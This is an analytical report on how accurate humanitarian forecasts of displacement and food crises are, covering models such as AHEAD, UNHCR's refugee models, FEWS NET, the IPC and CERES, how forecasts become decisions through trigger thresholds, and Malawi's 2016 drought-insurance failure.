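Kjærum and Madsen do not report how the two baselines did in these cases, but the "no change" rule would also have done badly. If the number of displaced people rises by 35.4%, a forecast of no change falls 26% short of the new number, and if the number doubles, it falls 50% short. AHEAD may still have beaten the rule where displacement grew fastest.

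### From an average error to a decision

An agency that uses AHEAD as a trigger mainly needs to know whether displacement will pass a threshold. Kjærum and Madsen therefore used the hindcasts to test how often an agency would have made the right decision. In their example, an agency acts whenever AHEAD forecasts an increase of more than 1,200 displaced people. It would have been right 69% of the time, either by acting before such an increase or by holding back when none came. Another 17% of its decisions would have been misses and 14% false alarms.

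With a threshold of 10,000 people, the agency would have acted only 12% of the time, and 90% of its decisions would have been right. But large surges are rare, so an agency that never acts may be right just as often. John Finley's score for tornado forecasts had the same weakness.

Judging the 90% requires knowing how often surges of more than 10,000 people occurred. Kjærum and Madsen do not report this, but their figures imply between 2 and 22 surges in every 100 decisions. Out of every 100 decisions, the agency acted in 12 and was wrong in ten. If all ten errors were false alarms, the agency correctly anticipated two surges and missed none, for a total of 2. If all ten were missed surges, it correctly anticipated 12 and missed ten, for a total of 22.

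| False alarms | Surges anticipated | Surges missed | All surges | Right decisions with AHEAD | Right decisions if the agency never acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 22 | 90 | 78 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 90 | 98 |

Never acting would have been right between 78% and 98% of the time. AHEAD does better than that only if more than half of its alarms are correct, so the 90% alone does not show that the model helps.

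Counting right decisions also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, although they are rarely equally harmful. In the bottom row, the agency acts 12 times to anticipate two surges. This would still be worthwhile if missing a surge did more than five times as much harm as a false alarm. That might be the case for checking on needs and identifying vulnerable families, which cost little and are useful even if no surge follows. It is less likely to be the case for telling people they may soon have to flee, since some might sell their belongings or leave unnecessarily. Kjærum and Madsen therefore recommend choosing the threshold to suit the agency's capacity and the risks of each activity.

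The developers' test of the Project 21 interviews is easier to interpret because the frequency of the event is known. They tested whether the interviews could predict if an area would be among the most violent quarter in the following month. An agency that acted whenever 40% or fewer of the people interviewed felt free to move around would have been right 81% of the time. An agency that never acted would have been right about 75% of the time, because about three-quarters of areas fall outside the most violent quarter. The interviews therefore seem to improve accuracy by only about six percentage points. The test covered violence rather than displacement, and the interviews overlapped too little with the displacement records for the developers to test the two together.

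### Newer models of refugee flows

UNHCR has developed two newer models, which forecast the number of people who become refugees or asylum seekers. Henningsen (2025), in *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement*, avoids forecasting exact numbers, partly because displacement figures are so uncertain during a crisis. Each month, the model estimates the probability of three outcomes for each country of origin:

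- a sudden increase that takes the flow of people above a threshold
- a flow above the threshold without a sudden increase
- a flow below the threshold

The thresholds range from 2,000 to 25,000 people a year, and the forecasts look one, three and six months ahead. Henningsen condenses 95 indicators into five combined ones, which keep about 90% of the variation in the data. Three sets of boosted trees then each distinguish between two of the outcomes, and a final step combines their results. The indicators include conflict forecasts from a separate model. Using these forecasts instead of old conflict data improved the results, but any error in them carries over into the displacement forecast.

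Sudden increases made up only about 3% of cases. The model's c-statistic, or AUROC, the measure used to test the Epic sepsis model, was above 0.79, which is well above chance. But in 1,000 cases, a model with a c-statistic of 0.79 might detect 21 of the 30 sudden increases and still raise more than 240 false alarms.

The model also tended to be overconfident when it gave a sudden increase a relatively high probability. Henningsen warns that an agency could misallocate resources by taking those probabilities at face value, and recommends using the model to support decisions rather than to trigger them automatically. The tests covered only four months, from March to June 2024. They compared the model with a rule that always predicts the most common outcome, which is easier to beat than a rule that repeats last month's outcome.

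In January 2026, UNHCR published a more detailed model for 25 African countries. *Modelling Gridded Forced Displacement Across Africa* divides the map into cells half a degree wide, or about 55 kilometres at the equator, and forecasts whether 0 to 10, 11 to 500 or more than 500 refugees will leave each cell in a month. The data come from UNHCR's own registration records. More than 90% of the monthly figures are zero, and less than 0.3% are above 500.

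UNHCR trained boosted trees and three kinds of neural network, then combined their forecasts. The baseline repeated the last recorded category. To compare them on the rare large movements, the developers used precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of events that the model flagged. A model can usually improve one at the expense of the other by changing how readily it raises an alarm. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises this trade-off on a scale from 0 to 1. These were the scores for movements of more than 500 people:

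| Months ahead | Repeating the last category | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The combined model clearly scored better than the baseline at every range, though both scores fell at longer ranges. Part of the gap may come from the measure, which gives higher scores to models that produce graded probabilities, while the baseline gives only a category.

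The combined model's advantage is much smaller when measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a single setting and which UNHCR reports for all three categories together. The model and the baseline both scored about 0.99 one month ahead and about 0.76 three months ahead. At six months, the model scored 0.67 and the baseline 0.65. Most cells stay in the same category from month to month, so repeating the last category works well overall. The model is mainly useful for large movements, and UNHCR acknowledges that the model still has difficulty with them.

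Results from the two UNHCR models seem to conflict on whether larger movements are easier to forecast. Henningsen found that scores improved as the threshold rose, and suggests that larger crises have clearer warning signs. In the African model, the largest movements were the hardest to forecast. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Henningsen's main measures tend to improve as an event becomes rarer, because a model can score well by giving it a low probability every time. Flows above a high threshold also include steady flows from well-known wars, which are easier to forecast than a sudden departure from one small area.

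### Why the start of a crisis is hard to forecast

In 2022, the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), reviewed research on conflict prediction to see whether agencies could use predictions to trigger anticipatory action. It concluded that agencies could not yet rely on the models alone. The models were good at forecasting that existing wars would continue but much worse at forecasting the onset of new ones, because past conflict was the best predictor of future conflict.

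A country at peace has no recent fighting for a model to learn from. It may have other risk factors, such as poverty or weak government, but these change slowly and are present in many countries that stay peaceful. They help identify where a war is more likely, but not when it will start. Wars also rarely start, so a model has few examples to train on.

More data and more complicated methods had not solved the problem. The review described one model with many indicators that did worse on some important measures than a simple model based only on ongoing conflict. It argued that until complex models clearly beat simple ones, agencies would reach more people affected by future conflict by sending aid to places where there is already fighting. Floods are different, because a map of this year's flooding is little help in predicting next year's.

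Even a correct conflict forecast may be of little use to an aid agency. Some of the models in the review counted a single death in a month as conflict, which gives almost no indication of how many people will need help. To forecast displacement, a model also has to predict how people will respond to violence. Nair and colleagues note that people often say they left because others were leaving, and a model built on national statistics cannot easily take this into account.

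The review is four years old, and it already pointed to newer models that were better at detecting outbreaks in peaceful places because they used news and other text. UNHCR's African model also beats its baseline on large movements. But the developers of all four displacement models still report difficulty with sudden increases, and some do not consider predicting new crises the main purpose. Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems* explains that displacement models identify places where known causes of displacement are persisting or getting worse, and do not necessarily try to predict entirely new crises.

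In its latest Foresight forecast, from April 2026, the Danish Refugee Council predicted that 4.2 million more people would be displaced by the end of 2027. According to Myanmar Now's *Forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million worldwide by 2027*, the forecast used data available at the end of 2025, so it left out people fleeing the current war in the Middle East. Anyone who treated the 4.2 million as a complete estimate would have failed to plan for people displaced by one of the year's largest new crises.

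### What official figures can verify

Comparing forecasts with official displacement figures can show whether a model predicts the next official figure better than a simple rule does, but not whether that figure is correct. The developers also train their models on these figures, so a model can learn reporting habits as well as the causes of displacement.

Nair and colleagues describe counting displaced people as a political process. Countries define displacement differently, national governments approve the numbers, and officials may adjust them in ways that outsiders cannot see. If a government consistently reports too few displaced people, a model that reproduces the undercount will score better than one that comes closer to the truth.

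Repeated figures also distort the results. When an office enters the old number again, the "no change" rule gets a perfect score for that month, regardless of how many people fled. AHEAD can score well in the same way by predicting no change.

How often displaced people are counted also varies widely. *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people* (Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz, 2022) found no comprehensive source of displacement data. The UN's migration agency, whose records the paper describes as among the most useful, had completed 120 rounds of data collection in Iraq by March 2021 but only five in the Philippines. Analysts can check a three-month forecast where counts are frequent, but may have nothing to compare it with elsewhere.

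It also matters whether a forecast predicts a stock or a flow. Foresight and AHEAD forecast a stock, the number of people displaced at a given time. A flow is the number of movements during a period, so someone who flees three times counts as three movements. In 2025 the two moved in opposite directions. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre's *Global Report on Internal Displacement 2026* recorded 32.3 million movements within countries because of conflict and violence, 60% more than in 2024 and the highest number on record. Yet the number of internally displaced people fell to 82.2 million by the end of the year, according to ARDD's *When the Numbers Fall, Don’t Look Away*.

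A stock forecast can therefore be accurate even in a year when many people move. If 10,000 people flee into a province while another 10,000 return home from it, the stock does not change. A forecast of no change scores perfectly, even though the agency has 10,000 new arrivals who need shelter.

Some crises fall outside the forecasts. Iran accounted for about a third of the conflict movements that IDMC recorded in 2025, but it is not among the countries listed for the Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026). UNHCR's African model uses registration records, so it leaves out people who flee within their own country and those who cross a border without registering. Where fighting keeps survey teams out of a district, AHEAD can still estimate how many people are displaced there, but nobody can check the estimate until someone can count them.

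## How accurate are food-crisis forecasts, and why is that hard to know?

Outside researchers have tested food-crisis forecasts more thoroughly than displacement forecasts, partly because FEWS NET publishes both its projections and its later assessments of the same places. Most projections match the later assessment, but they match least often where hunger is severe. A match also does not prove the forecast was right, because the same organisation usually makes both judgments.

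### Projections and later assessments

The largest test, *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021), covers 25 African countries from 2009 to 2020. It compares FEWS NET's medium-term projections with its later assessments for map cells half a degree wide. The two agreed 84% of the time. Agreement fell sharply as hunger became more severe, and most errors were overestimates of hunger.

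*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2024) examined FEWS NET reports published since 2016 for 24 African countries and Yemen. It compared each near-term projection with the assessment in the next report, about four months later. The comparison used the same areas that FEWS NET analyses, each of which is the overlap between a district and a livelihood zone (a region whose people get food and income in similar ways). Average accuracy was 78%, and 98.7% of projections were within one IPC phase of the later assessment.

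The two averages are not directly comparable. A grid divides livelihood zones into cells, so one correct projection for a large, stable zone counts as many correct cells. Bertetti and colleagues count each area once, which avoids this problem but gives an almost empty area as much weight as a crowded one. In their data, accuracy was about 3% lower from 2020 onward than in 2017–2019. The sharpest drop came in mid-2020, when FEWS NET overestimated how much hunger COVID-19 would soon cause, especially in Yemen and Sudan.

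They also scored three simple rules:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| FEWS NET's projection | 78% |
| Repeat the last assessment | 76% |
| Take the worse of the last two assessments | 74% |
| Repeat the assessment from the same season a year earlier | 67% |

FEWS NET beat the "no change" rule by only two percentage points. As with displacement, the rule does well because most places change little between reports, but it can never predict a change. If the rule was right in 76 cases out of 100, the phase changed in the other 24. FEWS NET was right in 78 cases, so it must have forecast at least two of those changes correctly. It could also have forecast all 24 correctly and been wrong in 22 cases where the phase stayed the same. An agency that needs early warning would want to know how many changes FEWS NET forecast correctly, but the averages don't show this.

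Accuracy also varied greatly between countries, from about 92% in Uganda and Cameroon to 60% in South Sudan and 57% in Somalia. Uganda is easy to forecast because it has enough food most of the time. In South Sudan, fighting often broke out too suddenly for analysts to allow for it. Accuracy in Somalia was especially low in late 2019, when much heavier rain than expected ended a long drought, causing flash floods and displacement. Weather may be the larger problem across the Greater Horn of Africa, where *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions* (Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva, 2020) found that uncertainty in weather forecasts mattered twice as much as conflict for FEWS NET's accuracy.

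### Accuracy, precision and recall

High accuracy can mean little when crises are rare, as John Finley's tornado forecasts showed. Suppose a tool forecasts whether each of 200 districts will reach phase 4 (Emergency), and ten of them do:

| | Emergency occurred | No emergency occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Tool forecast an emergency | 6 | 6 |
| Tool forecast no emergency | 4 | 184 |

- Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that were right: (6 + 184) ÷ 200 = 95%.
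- Precision is the share of forecast emergencies that occurred: 6 ÷ 12 = 50%.
- Recall is the share of actual emergencies that the tool forecast: 6 ÷ 10 = 60%.

A tool that never forecast an emergency would also be 95% accurate, but its recall would be zero. Anyone choosing a trigger needs to know both precision and recall.

The averages of 84% and 78% include many areas in phases 1 and 2, where an emergency was never likely, so they reveal little about how well FEWS NET forecasts phase 4, the level at which some agencies set their triggers.

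### FEWS NET and the IPC in Somalia

Seyffer and colleagues scored both FEWS NET's and the IPC's projections for Somalia from 2017 to 2025, and broke down the results by phase. For each district, they compared the projected phase that covered most of the district with the same system's later assessment. FEWS NET's projections matched in 61.8% of cases and the IPC's in 64.5%. FEWS NET was usually projecting four to eight months ahead and the IPC mostly two to five, so the difference does not show that the IPC forecasts better.

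For both FEWS NET and the IPC, fewer than half of the projections of phase 3 or phase 4 matched the later assessment. Areas projected to be in phase 4 (emergency) were later assessed at a lower phase more often than at phase 4. FEWS NET's projections were too high in 26.6% of all cases and too low in 11.6%. The IPC's were too high in 22.0% and too low in 13.6%.

The two systems gave largely similar assessments of current conditions but projected emergencies at different rates. In some southern and central districts, FEWS NET projected phase 4 or 5 in 20–30% of months, while the IPC did so in no more than 10%. A trigger set at phase 4 would therefore have released money much more often with FEWS NET's data than with the IPC's.

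In Zimbabwe, a FEWS NET projection of phase 4 triggers some of the Red Cross's drought measures. If FEWS NET and IPC projections differ there as they do in Somalia, switching to IPC projections during a FEWS NET shutdown would make the Red Cross act less often, without anyone having decided that it should. Seyffer and colleagues recommend setting a separate threshold for each source.

### The trouble with the later assessment

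All these percentages measure how closely a forecaster's projections match its own later assessments. FEWS NET's analysts make both, often with the same price data, local contacts and assumptions. If they misjudge how herders in a district cope with drought, both can be wrong in the same direction, and an evaluator will count the forecast as correct. Seyffer and colleagues therefore describe their test as a check of internal consistency rather than an independent validation. Weather forecasts are easier to check because rain gauge readings do not depend on the forecaster's judgment.

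Independent measures of hunger exist, but each has drawbacks. Bertetti and colleagues suggest comparing projections with WFP's household surveys, which record what people eat and how they cope when food runs short, though any one survey measure covers only part of what a phase describes. Researchers could also visit selected areas to check conditions, but doing this in many countries would be slow and expensive. Evaluators could score FEWS NET's projections against the IPC's assessments, and vice versa, although the two systems share some of their evidence.

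The assessment can also be disputed, and an evaluator who scores a forecast against a disputed phase is partly taking sides. In South Sudan in 2020, for example, consensus on the IPC analysis broke down, and ODI, a British think tank, published a review of the causes and consequences.

Other places have no assessment at all. Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* reports that 18 of the 65 countries and territories selected for a global review of 2025 had no usable data on acute hunger, because of restrictions on collecting or sharing data, lack of money, and low priority. It estimates that about 44 million people lived in their crisis-affected areas. If these crises are harder to forecast than the rest, the published accuracy figures are too high. Famine is also so rare that Seyffer and colleagues had too few cases to judge projections of phase 5.

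Satellites can fill some gaps, but they can also mislead. FEWS NET once tried to track cattle in East Africa from satellite images taken at noon. Analysts would have found no cattle in them, because the animals were sheltering under trees at that hour (Button, 2026, *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises*). People who knew the area could explain the mistake, but few of them may be able to work in a district under attack.

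### Forecasts that prevent the crisis they predict

If a forecast prompts aid that prevents a crisis, an evaluator who looks only at the outcome will record a false alarm. In UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, Hope Michelson, an agricultural economist who has evaluated the IPC, says of its analyses that "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong."

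Aid may explain some of the projections that were too high. Backer and Billing found that FEWS NET's errors appeared to be connected with humanitarian aid, climate and conflict. Povey (2026), in *5 Key Reasons FEWS NET Should Be a National and International Priority*, credits aid with averting the projected emergencies. Povey reports that, in Backer and Billing's results, nearly 86% of phase 4 projections for areas that received aid were followed by phase 3, and another 14% by phase 2. These shares add up to 100%, leaving no area in phase 4, so they probably cover only the projections that were too high. Measuring the effect of aid would also require figures for similar areas that received none.

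Seyffer and colleagues doubt that aid much affected their results, because few anticipatory schemes operated in Somalia at the time. But donors also use hunger projections to direct ordinary food aid, which is far larger. Anticipatory action frameworks received only 1% of international humanitarian assistance in 2025, according to *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026).

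The largest errors in Somalia were mostly projections of too much hunger, and they came near the end of major droughts or just after them. Analysts may have expected the effects of drought to last longer than they did. But aid may also have been at its highest by then, so the timing alone does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Telling a wrong forecast from an averted crisis

Evaluators can learn more by checking a forecast's assumptions separately from its conclusion. Food aid can keep people out of phase 4, but it doesn't affect rainfall. If analysts assumed the rains would fail and the rains were good, their forecast rested on a mistake, whatever the agencies did. If the rains failed as assumed, aid arrived in time and no crisis followed, it is more plausible that the aid prevented one. FEWS NET's analysts already write down their assumptions, and Button reports that the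 network is working on structured databases of them. Researchers could use these databases to score assumptions about rainfall, fighting and prices one by one. Prices would be the least clear test, because large food deliveries can lower them.

Forecasters could also publish two projections, one with the aid they expect and one without any. FEWS NET already makes part of this estimate. Its *Food Assistance Outlook Brief* (2026) explains that FEWS NET's count of people in need includes those in lower phases who would probably be in Crisis or worse without food aid. The IPC uses a different method. Where expected aid never arrives, an evaluator could compare the no-aid projection directly with what happens, but would need reliable records of how much aid reached each district and when.

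Comparing districts that received aid with those that did not is harder, because agencies send aid to the places in most danger, and these may end up worse off than the others even if the aid worked. A fairer comparison needs districts with similar forecasts where aid differed for some reason unrelated to need, such as a budget cut or a delayed ship.

Fixed thresholds offer another way to estimate the effect of aid. Districts just above a threshold receive money and those just below it do not, although their forecasts are nearly the same. If the districts above the threshold then do better, the aid was probably responsible. This method fails if analysts adjust borderline figures to put a district on one side of the threshold, and IPC working groups may do something similar.

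### People left uncounted

*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Michelson, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Food*, found that the IPC's counts of hungry people are more likely to be too low than too high. In 2021, the IPC had asked a group of US researchers to evaluate its work. In 21 interviews with IPC staff, partners and donors, the researchers repeatedly heard the concern that the IPC exaggerates the number of hungry people, perhaps to attract money.

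Under IPC rules, an area is in phase 3 when at least 20% of its people are in phase 3 or worse. Most working groups round this share to the nearest 5%, so an area recorded at 15% stays below the threshold. The researchers counted the areas at each percentage in nearly 10,000 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. They then used a smooth curve to estimate how many areas would be at each percentage if the threshold did not exist.

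Compared with the curve's prediction, there were 46% more areas at 15%, but 3% fewer at 20%, 15% fewer at 25% and 19% fewer at 30%. Economists call this pattern bunching and have found it in incomes just below a tax threshold. Nothing about hunger itself would make it cluster just below an administrative limit, so the working groups probably gave some borderline areas the lower phase.

Groups may also record too few people in areas far from the threshold, so bunching cannot measure the total undercount. For 1,849 of the assessments, the researchers had the household survey results that the groups had used. By averaging the indicators, they estimated that 293.1 million people were in phase 3 or worse, compared with the IPC's 226.9 million. The difference of 66.2 million is more than a fifth of the higher figure, and only about 6.5% of the difference arose near the 20% threshold. The totals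 count some people more than once because groups assessed the same areas repeatedly, so the IPC did not miss 66.2 million different people at one time.

The estimate assumes that the average of the indicators is a fair standard. IPC analysts are trained not to take a simple average, because the same answer can mean different things in different places. Eating wild foods, for example, is normal for well-fed households in some areas and a sign of desperation in others. The researchers left out each indicator in turn to check whether any single one was responsible for the result, and the undercount remained.

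Working groups might also have lowered their counts because they expected food aid to arrive. Only Afghanistan had enough data to test this explanation, and the statistical link was too weak to confirm it or rule it out.

The undercount was larger where the indicators disagreed, which suggests that groups choose a lower number when they are unsure. Kathy Baylis, another of the researchers, told UC Santa Barbara that the groups seem to worry about being accused of exaggerating. Michelson and colleagues propose that groups explain their reasons when an assessment differs substantially from the survey results, which would let outsiders check that reasoning. They do not recommend abandoning the consensus process.

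### High projections and low counts

The IPC can undercount the people who need help now, and its projections of the phase an area will reach months later can still be too high, because these are separate quantities. The projections are too high most markedly for phase 4. Michelson and colleagues found no undercount of people in phase 4 or worse.

The undercount may explain some of the projections that seem too high. Suppose the IPC projects phase 3 for a district, and 22% of its people turn out to be in phase 3 or worse. The projection was correct, but if the working group records only 15%, the district stays in phase 2 and an evaluator will score the projection as too high. The undercount is unlikely to explain the errors in phase 4, because the study found no undercount there.

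An agency would therefore be wrong to lower every IPC figure just because emergency (phase 4) projections tend to be too severe. It could reasonably treat those projections with caution and still budget for more hungry people than the current count shows.

### Machine-learning models

Machine-learning models have so far had similar trouble predicting the start of a crisis. *Predicting Food-Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning* (Busker et al., 2024) tested a boosted-tree model. Three months ahead, the model detected 20% of the 96 crises that began in mainly herding areas and 20–50% of the 22 that began in areas that mix herding and farming. Its eight-month forecasts for these areas were about as good as FEWS NET's over a short test period, from 2019 to 2022.

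Machefer and colleagues carried out the most extensive recent test, using monthly data for 80 countries from 2007 to 2024. They trained models to forecast FEWS NET and IPC phases three, six and nine months ahead, and always tested them on later months than those used for training. The best model significantly outperformed a rule that repeated the last available phase when predicting whether an area would be in phase 3 or worse. As with UNHCR's African model, part of the advantage came from a scoring method that favours forecasts expressed as probabilities.

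The models were much less successful at forecasting phase 4 or a worsening crisis. Such cases made up less than 5% of the total in half of the test periods, so the models had few examples. The researchers therefore focused on forecasting phase 3 or worse.

Even for that task, a score can depend more on how common crises are in the data than on how well the model predicts them. In Afghanistan, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.963 with IPC data and 0.404 with FEWS NET data. The IPC records began in 2017 and showed a crisis in 90.7% of cases, while the longer FEWS NET records showed one in 29.3%. Random guesses would have scored about 0.91 and 0.29, so most of the gap comes from the difference in crisis rates.

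These models could be most useful where assessments are missing. When Machefer and colleagues withheld the last known phase from the models that can handle missing data, no performance measure fell by more than seven percentage points. But nobody can confirm a forecast for an area without an assessment until someone carries one out. The models are also trained on the IPC's classifications, so they may reproduce its undercount.

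A model can forecast a crisis well without showing how to prevent it. Machefer and colleagues separately estimated what raises the probability of a crisis three months later. The level of food prices was the model's most useful predictor, but they detected no effect of price level on that probability. Armed conflict contributed little to the model's predictions, yet a sharp rise in conflict events raised the probability of a crisis by between 1.7 and 4.9 percentage points, depending on the data source. The model relies on stable differences between places, while sudden shocks push a particular area into crisis. These causal estimates are only moderately robust, because factors missing from the data could explain some of the effects. Still, an agency that chose its aid programme based on the model's most important predictors could fund the wrong kind of aid.

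### CERES and public grading

FEWS NET and the IPC publish a most likely phase rather than a probability, so evaluators cannot test whether their forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A newer system, CERES (Calibrated Early-warning and Risk Estimation System), publishes probabilities. It estimates the chance of phase 3 or worse, phase 4 or worse, and famine within 90 days in each of 43 countries (Pedersen, 2026). It updates these estimates every week using data on rainfall, vegetation, conflict, food consumption, cereal prices and current IPC phases.

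CERES records each forecast in a public ledger before anyone knows the outcome. After 90 days, a program compares the forecast with the latest IPC phase and adds a grade. The ledger keeps a history of changes, so outsiders should be able to see if someone alters or removes an old forecast. Pedersen also announced in advance which measures the system would report and how many forecasts each would require, which makes it harder to pick flattering results later.

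The main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the crisis occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For example, a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the crisis occurs and 0.49 if it does not.

Pedersen's paper contains no evidence that CERES can forecast new crises, as Pedersen acknowledges. CERES had an average Brier score of 0.0066, where zero is perfect, on four severe past crises in Somalia, South Sudan, Ethiopia and Yemen. But Pedersen had set the model's weights knowing about all four. The test also included no case without a crisis, so a tool that always forecast one with certainty would have scored zero. Pedersen founded Northflow Technologies, which sells subscriptions to CERES. Pedersen plans to have outside experts review the weights.

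The planned grading is also weak because Pedersen intends to compare CERES with the historical rate of crises across all the countries, which is about 65%. That baseline is easy to beat, since countries already in crisis usually remain so. In Pedersen's test of the four crises, a baseline that started from the current phase scored much better than the historical rate, at 0.0494 against 0.2275 (lower is better).

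The grades also depend on the IPC, so an undercount or a crisis averted by aid can make a good forecast look wrong. According to Northflow Technologies' *CERES Dashboard*, the first forecasts became due for grading on 7 June 2026. If the IPC or FEWS NET has not published suitable data when a forecast is due, the ledger lists the forecast as "awaiting data". This is most likely to happen in countries where war or government restrictions keep survey teams away.

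## How does a forecast become an action, and should a person be able to stop it?

An agency cannot decide whether to spend money based only on a forecast such as a 30% chance of famine or a projection of IPC phase 4. Someone has to choose how likely or severe a crisis must look before the agency acts. That choice determines how often the agency acts in vain and how often it acts too late, so a good forecast can still lead to bad decisions.

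### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple rule for choosing a threshold. An agency should act when p, the probability of the event, exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would prevent if the event occurs. Acting costs C whether or not the event occurs, while waiting costs p × L on average, so acting is cheaper when C is less than p × L.

Suppose it costs $30 to help a family move its grain and animals before a flood, and that this would save $120 worth of property. The threshold for acting is then 30/120, or 25%. If the chance of a flood is 40%, waiting costs $48 on average, so the agency should act. If the chance is 10%, waiting costs only $12, so it should not. At 25%, three of every four actions would be in vain and the agency would still break even, so a tool can be worth following even if most of its alarms are false.

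L includes only the loss that acting prevents. If the family could save just half its property, L would be $60 and the threshold would rise to 50%. The rule also assumes that the probabilities are right. Henningsen's refugee model was overconfident about sudden increases, and an agency that follows an overconfident model will act too often.

Many forecasts, including those of FEWS NET and the IPC, come without probabilities. For these, planners can use hindcasts to count how often each possible trigger would have been right, as the Danish Refugee Council did with AHEAD at thresholds of 1,200 and 10,000 people. The table gives invented results for 100 seasons, 20 of which had a drought. Acting costs $30 per family and a missed drought costs $120.

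| Trigger | Times the agency acts | Droughts anticipated | Droughts missed | Total cost | Cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 20 | $2,400 | $800 |
| Strict | 10 | 8 | 12 | $1,740 | $780 |
| Moderate | 22 | 14 | 6 | $1,380 | $900 |
| Sensitive | 36 | 17 | 3 | $1,440 | $1,200 |

The moderate trigger has the lowest total cost. Switching to the sensitive trigger would add 14 actions, but only three of them (21%) would anticipate a drought, which is below the 25% needed to break even.

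### Who pays for a miss

In the last column, the agency bears only $40 of the $120 loss, perhaps through a more expensive relief operation later, and the family bears the other $80. The agency's own threshold is then 30/40, or 75%. The agency saves money by choosing the strict trigger, but that trigger costs the agency and families combined $360 more than the moderate one.

Donors and agencies usually set the thresholds, but most of the harm from a miss falls on people who had no part in the choice. An agency can correct for this by counting the losses of families in full and asking them which losses matter most. But if a donor pays for every false alarm, the agency may set the threshold too low and use up money that another district will need.

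Agencies can also wait for a better forecast, an option the basic rule leaves out. Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, study when to send supplies ahead of a storm, using Typhoon Noru (2022) as an example. Supplies sent early can reach people sooner, but the storm may change course and leave them in the wrong place or destroy them. Planners can wait if they can deliver within hours, but if delivery takes days they must commit while the forecast is still uncertain. A readiness trigger eases this problem because an agency can prepare cheaply on a weak forecast and then need less time to act once a better one arrives.

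### Requiring two conditions

Requiring two conditions, as the Somali drought protocol does with rainfall and hunger, reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Suppose each condition is met in 16 of 20 drought seasons and in 16 of 80 other seasons. A trigger that used only one condition would miss four droughts and raise 16 false alarms. If the two conditions' errors are independent, a trigger that required both would miss about seven droughts and raise about three false alarms. At $30 per action and $120 per missed drought, requiring both is slightly cheaper. At $240 per missed drought, using only one would be cheaper.

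The benefit is smaller when both conditions depend on the same evidence. FEWS NET's analysts use rainfall data too, so one bad reading could affect both conditions of the Somali trigger.

Adding a second condition to a trigger also adds a second data source that can fail. Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action* reports that the Somali protocol was triggered in January 2025, just as the US funding freeze shut down FEWS NET. The Red Cross and its partners then had to consider whether IPC data could replace it. An agency should decide beforehand what to do when one source is missing, because a trigger that needs both will otherwise not activate. Anticipation Hub suggests that overestimating hunger may be better than systematically underestimating it, but warns that this means acting more often in situations milder than the scheme was meant for, which matters when money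 is short.

### Drought insurance in Malawi

In 2016, an automatic trigger failed to release money during a severe drought. The trigger was part of the insurance that African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency, offers governments through an affiliated company. ARC's model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite rainfall data to estimate whether a typical crop received enough water. It then estimates how many people a shortfall will affect and the cost of helping them. The insurance pays if the estimated cost at the end of the season exceeds an agreed threshold.

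Malawi paid $4.7 million to insure its 2015/16 season against drought. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017) reports that the policy would pay up to $30 million if the model estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people, with a response cost above $58.58 million. Reeves wrote for ActionAid, a charity that campaigns against this kind of insurance, but the main facts are undisputed.

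Malawi's president declared an emergency in April 2016. In May, an assessment by the government, UN agencies and charities found that 6.5 million people would need food aid. Africa RiskView estimated that drought had affected 20,594 people, so the insurance did not pay. The model placed all of them in two central districts, although field studies had found the worst conditions in the south.

The main error was the model's assumption that farmers grew maize varieties that take 120 to 140 days to mature. Many had switched to a 90-day variety, and ARC explained in Intelligent Insurer's *African Risk to pay-out $8m for drought after risk model is recalibrated* that the season's rainfall had been particularly bad for this faster crop. Malawian researchers found that the 90-day variety made up about 60% of the maize. Correcting the assumption raised the model's estimate to about two million people,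 enough for a payout.

ARC announced a payment of $8.1 million in November 2016, and the money arrived in January 2017. Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May and start distributing food by August. The payment was about 2% of the $395 million the government estimated it needed.

ARC maintained that the model was sound and the input was wrong. That distinction made no difference to people waiting for food, though it matters to a developer. In its interim analysis, ARC suggested that the mistake might have come from fitting the model to past droughts instead of current farming. A hindcast, which tests the model on past seasons, may not reveal this kind of error, because the old assumption can be correct for those seasons.

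Even the corrected figure was less than a third of the government's. The model estimates how many people a drought affects, while the government's assessment counted everyone who could not meet their food needs. According to Reeves, the model also left out rising food prices and the effects of earlier disasters. About 2.8 million Malawians had already been short of food in the previous lean season, and by May maize cost over 60% more than its three-year average for that time of year.

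Malawi had no agreed way to challenge the result, and ARC confirmed to Reeves that it had no set process for reviewing payout decisions. ARC said there had been no negotiation, only an agreement to change the crop in the policy. A senior Malawian official said that ARC had first refused a review and that the government had then taken its case to ARC's board. Germany, one of ARC's main funders, publicly opposed setting a precedent for negotiating payouts when the agreed conditions had not been met.

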